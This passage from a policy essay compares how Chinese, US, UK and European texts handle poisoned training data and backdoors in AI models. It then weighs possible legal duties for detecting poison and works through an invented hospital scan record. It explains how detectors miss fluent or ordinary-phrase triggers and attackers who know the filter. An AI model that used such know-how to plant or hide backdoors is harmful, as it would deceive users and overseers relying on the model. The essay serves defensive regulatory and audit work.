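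For data or models from outside, the agencies suggest requiring a formal certificate that they are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poison can easily sign this, since it doesn't know of any. A more useful recommendation for buyers is that suppliers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide evidence that these work, such as test results. A supplier could plant test poison and report the true-positive rate for each kind, along with the false-positive rate on clean data.

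The agencies also recommend using anomaly detection before training to remove examples that deviate statistically from the rest. This helps against crude poisoning, but Wu and colleagues' poisoned examples were *less* surprising than the clean ones. The agencies don't specify an acceptable error rate. They describe filtering web-scale data as "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods.

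Some of the advice has aged badly or could mislead an investigator:

- **Adding clean data:** The agencies suggest outnumbering a small amount of poison with more clean examples. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, extra clean images made a backdoor much stronger.
- **Discarding suspicious data:** The agencies advise against storing it, but an investigator would need a quarantined copy as evidence.
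- **Telling poisoning from drift:** Drift is a change over time in the data that a system receives. The agencies associate gradual changes in performance with drift and abrupt ones with an attack. But a backdoor needn't affect ordinary performance, so steady results don't rule out poisoning.

The strictest advice is that an organisation without the resources to check web-crawled data properly shouldn't use it until some infrastructure exists for establishing trust. Few organisations could do that checking, because nobody has shown how to check a large web crawl for rare poisoned examples.

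### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was the model for a European standard. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a specification developed from the code in April 2025. In December, it turned the specification into EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Many of the standard's provisions match the code almost word for word.

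The UK code and the European standard both use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. In the UK code, "shall" only indicates a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so a company that ignores it doesn't in itself break the law. The European standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, but that obligation doesn't apply to companies. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes the standard as "globally applicable", meaning organisations anywhere can use it.

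The provision most relevant to poisoned data states that developers are likely to discover poison in public data only after training, "if at all". They must therefore document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection.

Suppose a security researcher reports that an attacker bought a website in March and filled it with poisoned text. A developer with these records can quickly check whether and when it collected pages from that site. But if the records contain only addresses and dates, the developer may not be able to establish what a page contained when it was collected. For that, it also needs a saved copy, or at least a hash to compare with someone else's copy.

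ETSI requires documentation of public data but only recommends what that documentation should include at minimum. China's data standard is stricter because it requires the web address. A developer that records neither addresses nor dates could hardly use its documentation to look up a reported attack.

Developers, operators and those who manage the data must also "apply checks and sanitisation" to data and inputs, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content, so removing duplicates alone would probably not be enough. But the standard doesn't specify which kinds of poison to look for or how much of it a check may miss.

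Once a system is in use, its operator must log what the system and its users do. The operator is only advised to analyse those logs for anomalies, including ones that poisoning might cause. It could therefore meet the logging requirement without ever reading the logs, but it would then have little chance of noticing a backdoor before a customer did.

The standard requires developers to tell operators about security threats they can't resolve, and operators to pass the information on to users, but it sets no deadline for telling a regulator about poisoned data. Probable poisoning in a model that can't be replaced yet would surely count as a threat the developer can't resolve. An unexplained anomaly is less clear, since the developer doesn't know whether there is a threat. The developer could reasonably tell the operator about it if the possible harm is serious, without presenting it as an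 attack.

Developers must publish hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can detect a swapped model. They have no equivalent duty to publish hashes of datasets. The more general duty to track and authenticate assets probably covers a developer's own copies of a dataset, but it doesn't give customers a hash to check their copies against.

### NIST's taxonomy and California's laws

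*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard reference in the United States for types of attack. It classifies attacks and sets out shared terms for them, and poisoning is one of the main categories for both predictive and generative AI. NIST describes it as guidance, so it imposes no duties.

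NIST's taxonomy also covers possible defences and the limitations of some of them. When the previous edition came out, SecurityWeek reported NIST's warning that there was no foolproof way to protect AI systems. A company can still use the taxonomy to decide which kinds of poisoned data to plant when it tests a detector.

Two binding California laws are relevant to data poisoning, though neither mentions it as enacted. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. A developer that filters out poisoned data might therefore have to disclose the filtering in general terms, but the law doesn't require any filtering.

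SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights against theft and tampering. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A backdoor could lead to such an incident, for example if it contributed to a catastrophe, but finding poisoned data is not by itself an incident.

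### The requirements compared

None of these texts sets a maximum miss rate or false-positive rate for detecting poisoned data. China's 96% and 98% figures are pass rates for a dataset's content, so they don't measure how well a detector works.

| Text | Binding? | Prevent | Look for | Record | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's service standard and data standard | Recommended, but relevant to registration | Filter illegal content; separate labelling from review | Backdoors; poisoned data (optional) | Sources, filtering and backdoor inspections | Respond to data incidents; no deadline for reporting poison |
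| Joint guidance from NSA and partners | No | Signed data, hashes and reliable suppliers | Anomalies, inaccurate data and changes in performance | Every change to the data | No duty |
| ETSI standard and UK code | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Access controls, checks and sanitisation | Unexpected behaviour in the logs (recommended) | Origin and use of public data | Unresolved threats, to operators and users |
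| Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy | No | Possible defences and their limits | Known types of attack | No duty | No duty |
| California's AB 2013 | Yes | No duty on poison | No duty on poison | Public summary of datasets and any cleaning | No incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for the most powerful models | Protection of unreleased weights (largest developers) | Catastrophic risks | Published safety framework (largest developers) | Critical safety incidents, whatever the cause |

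## Turning a detection result into a duty that can be checked

It would be hard to write a rule that limits poisoned data the way rules limit lead in paint. A laboratory can measure the lead in any tin and compare it with the limit, but a detector's flags are only evidence of poison, and their number depends on a threshold that the company chooses. A scan with no flags also proves little, especially against an attacker who knows the detector.

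Lawmakers could still write a duty that requires the data to be free of poison, certain checks to be run, the detector to pass a test, or someone to investigate the data it flags.

### Requiring poison-free data

A duty to have poison-free data is easy to state and lets the provider choose its methods. It also gives the provider a reason to start with safe sources.

Nobody can tell whether a provider has complied with a rule that prescribes an outcome. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes this as the basic weakness of such rules. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the emission limits in the laboratory, but on the road they apparently emitted up to 40 times as much as those limits implied. Regulators found out only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. An auditor has no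 comparable test for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

The duty would also favour careless providers. A provider that searches thoroughly and finds 50 poisoned records has proof of its own breach, while one that barely searches can honestly say it knows of none.

Such a duty also does not fit the AI Act, which requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable", not zero. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, takes this to mean that providers should be able to explain why the remaining risk is minor, or why safeguards and benefits outweigh it. A provider whose scan misses some poison can still give this explanation if it knows roughly what the scan misses.

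A narrower rule can work if it names the data that must be absent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that required destroying pirated datasets and certifying that no deployed model had been trained on them. A developer could support such a certificate with hashes and a complete training log, and an auditor could check it. The same approach would work for a list of the Pravda network's domains, but not for poison that nobody has identified yet.

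### Requiring certain checks

A law could instead require a provider to compare hashes, scan the data, have someone read the flags, and keep records of each step. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for this general kind of rule, which they call management-based regulation, because AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed technical rules. Under this approach, each company writes its own plan for finding and reducing risks, follows it, and keeps it up to date, and regulators or outside auditors can inspect it.

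Such duties have had some success in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite studies finding that toxic air pollution fell in US states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illness fell after food companies had to make safety plans.

Checks are also easy to audit. An auditor can read the logs, rerun the scan on the saved data, and see whether it flags the same examples. Companies already prepare for similar audits. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of people who manage data for machine learning, includes a scenario in which auditors want evidence of accuracy checks and bias assessments, and documentation of how the company handled the data.

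But a company can correctly carry out a check that doesn't work. For example, it could run a perplexity filter on every dataset, keep flawless logs, and still miss nearly all of the fluent poison that Wu and colleagues tested. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge in *Management-Based Regulation* that it is often unclear what counts as "good management".

### Requiring the detector to pass a test

A duty could therefore require a company's detector to find planted poison at a stated rate. This would test whether the detector works, not just whether the company ran it.

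The rule would need to set the number of poisoned examples the tester plants and the confidence level, as well as a detection rate. Suppose it requires a detector to catch at least 95% of a certain kind of poison, and the tester plants 300 examples. Catching 285, exactly 95%, isn't enough, because a slightly worse detector could easily do that by luck. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 95%, the detector has to catch 292. A detector with a true rate of 98% would still fail this test about one time in seven. The rule also has to limit false positives, since a detector could otherwise pass by flagging every record.

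The main objection is that companies will design for the test. According to The Regulatory Review, the first American air bags had to pass crash tests with dummies the size of an average man. The air bags protected many people but killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents, and regulators now require dummies of several sizes. A detector designed to pass a test that uses meaningless strings as triggers could similarly miss a trigger that is a topic.

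The tester can respond by planting several kinds of poison without announcing which. Forethought outlines a harder test for research purposes, in which the defenders freeze their methods and a team of attackers gets more and more help until it succeeds. The attackers can first insert large amounts of data, then try repeatedly against the frozen methods, and finally look inside the partly trained model. An auditor who ran such a test could report how much help the attackers needed, which is more informative than a pass. The result would still cover only the attacks that this team thought of.

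### Requiring a response to flags

Banks already have a duty to report suspicious transactions. According to FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, a bank must file a report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" certain kinds of wrongdoing. The bank generally has 30 days from when it first detects the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect.

An equivalent rule for training data might give a company 14 days to read each flagged example and either record an innocent cause or start an investigation. The company would meet this duty by looking into the example properly and on time, even if it reached the wrong conclusion about whether the example was poisoned. An auditor could check this from the dates and the reviewers' notes.

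The weakness is that the company controls the number of flags. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank limited the alerts from its monitoring software from at least 2009 to 2014. The bank capped the alerts from the six rules that produced the most, so that it could manage with about 30 investigators.

The bank's staff sampled transactions just below the cut-off for alerts, and in one year half of those they reviewed led to a suspicious activity report. When the bank later re-examined part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. A duty to handle every alert within 30 days would not have exposed the missed cases, because they never became alerts.

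It makes sense to combine a duty to respond with a test that uses planted poison, because the test would expose a detection threshold that is too high. Somebody other than the detector's operator should run the test. In 2010, U.S. Bank's regulator objected that the person who had validated the bank's monitoring software was also responsible for it.

The four duties differ in what an outside auditor could establish:

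| Duty | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-free data | The data and every possible trigger | Only whether known bad files or sources are absent |
| Certain checks | Logs, saved data and the detector | Whether the company ran the checks, but not whether they work |
| A tested detector | The detector and planted poison that the company hasn't seen | Error rates for the kinds of poison planted |
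| A response to flags | All flags, dates, notes and past thresholds | Whether the company investigated its flags on time |

Much of this access isn't available today. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that fully validating the quality of training data often requires more access than current rules give anyone. California, for example, requires a public summary of a dataset's sources, but an auditor could not rerun a scan using only that summary.

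### When a duty rewards not looking

Some duties begin only when a company knows certain facts. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires online services to report certain kinds of child sexual exploitation after they obtain "actual knowledge" of the facts. A similar rule for poisoned data would give suppliers a reason not to scan, because scanning could give them the knowledge that triggers the duty.

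*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analysed this problem with a model in which firms can pay to find out how risky their products are. Suppose a supplier would make a profit of 100 if it showed buyers a good scan result and 20 if it showed them a bad one, and each result is equally likely.

If a supplier has to disclose the result of a scan, buyers know that a silent supplier hasn't scanned. They assume an average risk, which gives the supplier a profit of, say, 55. Scanning would bring an average profit of 60, so the supplier will scan only if a scan costs less than 5. If disclosure is voluntary, the supplier can hide a bad result, so buyers are more suspicious of silence and a silent supplier makes perhaps 50. Scanning then brings either 100 or 50, which is 75 on average, so the supplier will scan if a scan costs less than 25.

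These numbers are invented, but firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model also gather less information when they must disclose it. They found that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the value of the extra information gathered outweighs the harm from withholding bad news. The difference disappears if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, because buyers then no longer need to worry about the risk. Such liability would be hard to apply to poisoning, since an injured patient would have to show that an AI model's bad advice caused the injury.

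Companies can also avoid writing their findings down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers came to dominate companies' responses to cyberattacks, partly because they can supposedly keep the findings confidential. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), lawyers restricted written reports even more after a US court ordered a company to give its investigators' report to the people suing it. Lawfare's *The Cyberlaw Podcast* gives Wolff's estimate that up to 95% of breaches result in no written investigation report.

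A record of suspicious training data might well get the same treatment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that any log of a model's use could become evidence in a lawsuit. But the people interviewed for the cybersecurity research generally thought the benefits of preventive security work far outweighed the legal risk of creating documents. Fear of lawsuits therefore seems to affect what companies write down more than whether they protect themselves.

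Regulators could require companies to test their data, whatever the companies already know about it. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would do no damage if the government could perfectly control how much information firms gather, but regulators usually know too little for that. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one. A duty to scan for poisoned data would have a similar gap if the regulator listed only the triggers that were common when it wrote the rule.

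Regulators can also punish a company for choosing not to know about a problem. In April 2012, U.S. Bank stopped sampling cases below its cut-off. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped because the samples showed an ongoing problem. It classed the bank's violations as wilful, which in this area of law includes wilful blindness. FinCEN later also imposed a $450,000 penalty on the bank's former chief operational risk officer. However, banks already had a duty to monitor transactions, whereas a company with no duty to scan its data breaks no rule by leaving it unscanned.

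A duty to test could also have side effects. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* presents a model in which firms that must share information about security breaches may spend too much on detection and too little on prevention. A firm that must test its training data might similarly buy an expensive scanner but still let hundreds of employees edit the database. Any duty to scan should therefore come with a duty to control who can change the data.

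### Informing auditors without informing attackers

An auditor needs to know how a filter works, but an attacker can use the same knowledge to get past it. In one test described earlier, the share of poison that *TraceGuard*'s filter caught fell from 100% to 13% when the attacker knew how it worked.

Banks have long had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums to avoid a report. This is illegal, and in its 2025 guidance FinCEN expects banks to look for it, though a sum close to $10,000 isn't enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report. The threshold remains useful even though it is public, because banks also watch for people trying to stay below it.

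The usual proposal for a secret filter is to disclose it only to a regulator. Coglianese and Crum suggest that regulators could have access to a company's documentation and training data, but leave open whether test results should also go to the public. It would be sensible for companies to publish the kinds of poison tested, the error rates and the time taken to review flags, and to give the exact threshold, the features the filter measures and the planted examples only to the regulator.

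If a regulator held the details of many companies' filters, someone could steal them. Companies may also withhold information from the regulator. U.S. Bank's compliance staff consistently avoided telling regulators about problems unless specifically asked, so a rule would have to list exactly what a company must hand over.

Secrecy can also hide a weak filter. An auditor could measure how much a company depends on secrecy by testing the filter twice, first with poison from people who don't know how it works and then with poison from people who do. If the share of poison caught falls only from 95% to 90%, publishing how the filter works would do little damage. If it falls to 10%, an employee who leaks the details could make the filter almost useless, so the company needs other defences whether or not it publishes anything.

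### Too many flags or too few

Severe penalties for missing a problem can lead to many useless reports. Takáts modelled this for money laundering in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. If fines for failing to report are too high, banks report transactions that are hardly suspicious, and investigators get less information from a larger number of reports. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, describes the same habit, known as defensive filing. Such filing protects the bank from its regulator but is unlikely to help the police.

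*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. The banks filed more reports afterwards, and not only low-quality ones. This suggests that inspecting how a bank handles its cases can avoid some of the damage that fining it for each missed case might do.

It helps to set separate thresholds for reviewing a possibly poisoned example and for reporting it. A supplier can set a low threshold for its own reviewers, read several hundred flagged examples, and tell a regulator about the one cluster it can't explain. The regulator then doesn't have to read the hundreds that turned out to be scanning errors or duplicates.

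The threshold for reading should depend on the possible harm. Reading a flagged record is worthwhile if

$$P > \frac{c}{H}$$

where $P$ is the chance that the record is poisoned, $c$ is the cost of reading it, and $H$ is the harm that finding a poisoned record would prevent. If reading costs $5 and the harm is $50, as it might be for a program that sorts film reviews, at least one flag in ten should be right. If the harm is $50,000, as it might be in a hospital, reading is worthwhile even if only one flag in 10,000 is right.

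In practice, $P$ and $H$ are rough guesses, so the formula is more useful for comparing two systems than for calculating an exact threshold.

Safety law can require more than this. Teichmann interprets the AI Act in light of the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing so is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. A hospital supplier would therefore have to keep reading somewhat past the point where the two sides of the formula are equal. Teichmann also expects providers to adopt better methods as these become established, so a detector that was reasonable in 2026 may not be in 2028.

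Reviewers can check whether a threshold is too high by reading a random sample of examples from just below it, as U.S. Bank's staff did. If half of the sample is suspicious, the threshold is far too high. If all 200 examples in a sample have innocent explanations, the company has some support for keeping the threshold, but that support covers only poison its reviewers can recognise.

### A record of one scan

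Suppose a supplier fine-tunes a language model for hospitals on 50,000 referral letters, each with a label for how soon a specialist should see the patient. Before training, a scan flags 600 letters. The supplier could keep the following record, in which all the figures are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Export of 2 March from six clinics: 50,000 letters. The hospital group holds a copy of the SHA-256 hash. |
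| Detector | Perplexity filter, version 2.1, which scores each letter separately. |
| Threshold | Fixed on 4 March, before the scan. It flagged 20 of 2,000 verified clean letters, or 1.0% (95% interval: 0.6% to 1.5%). |
| Planted test: meaningless string | Caught 300 of 300. Miss rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. |
| Planted test: odd sentence structure | Caught 246 of 300. Miss rate below about 22%, with 95% confidence. |
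| Planted test: ordinary medical phrase | Caught 9 of 300. The filter is nearly useless against this kind. |
| Scan result | 600 letters flagged, or 1.2%. |
| Review | Two clinicians read all 600, mixed with 300 random unflagged letters. Causes: 412 scanning errors, 131 rare drug names, 45 copies of a template. They could not explain 12, and found nothing suspicious in the unflagged letters. |
| Investigation | The 12 letters end with the same odd sentence, have the label "not urgent", and come from one account at one clinic. The clinic no longer has the login records. Five small models trained with these letters and five trained without them showed no difference. |
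| Conclusion and decision | Unexplained anomaly. Train without any of that account's 140 letters. Allow the model to move patients up the queue but not down. |
| Remaining risk | Poison with an ordinary phrase as its trigger would probably get through. Not tested: correctly labelled poison, attackers who know the filter, and backdoors already in the base model. |
| Reopen if | The hash changes, the clinic finds that someone misused the account, a hospital reports strange ratings, the base model changes, or a better detector becomes available. Otherwise review in 12 months. |

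At the false-positive rate measured on the verified letters, 50,000 clean letters would produce about 300 to 750 flags, so the 600 flags are not alarming by themselves. The 12 letters stand out because of what they have in common.

The 300 unflagged letters provide only a little reassurance. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 49,400 unflagged letters, or 494, could still contain poison that the clinicians would recognise, and some experiments planted a backdoor with about 50. If the dataset contained 50 letters with an ordinary phrase as the trigger, the scan would probably have flagged only one or two. This is why the model is not allowed to move patients down the queue.

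The supplier could replace the whole record with the sentence "no poisoning was detected", which would be true because the investigation didn't establish any. The sentence would also be true if the supplier had set the threshold so high that nothing exceeded it, or had never scanned the letters. A hospital that received only this sentence wouldn't learn about the 12 letters, or that the filter misses nearly all poison of one kind.

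If the supplier has room for only two sentences, it could write, "We did not confirm any poisoning, but we removed 12 letters that we could not explain. Our scan would miss most poison that uses ordinary medical phrases."

An auditor could check most of the full record. The hash shows whether the saved letters are the ones the supplier scanned, and rerunning the filter should produce the same 600 flags. The auditor could also have another clinician reread some of the 588 letters with innocent explanations, and plant new poison to check the error rates. These checks wouldn't establish that the other letters are clean, and the supplier doesn't claim that in the record.

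Not every scan needs this much paperwork. The 2025 FinCEN guidance doesn't require banks to document a decision not to report a transaction, and if they choose to, a short statement is usually enough. The hospital supplier could likewise record one cause for each of the 588 explained letters and write at length only about the other 12. It can give the hospital the whole record except the exact threshold and the planted letters, which it can send to the regulator in confidence.
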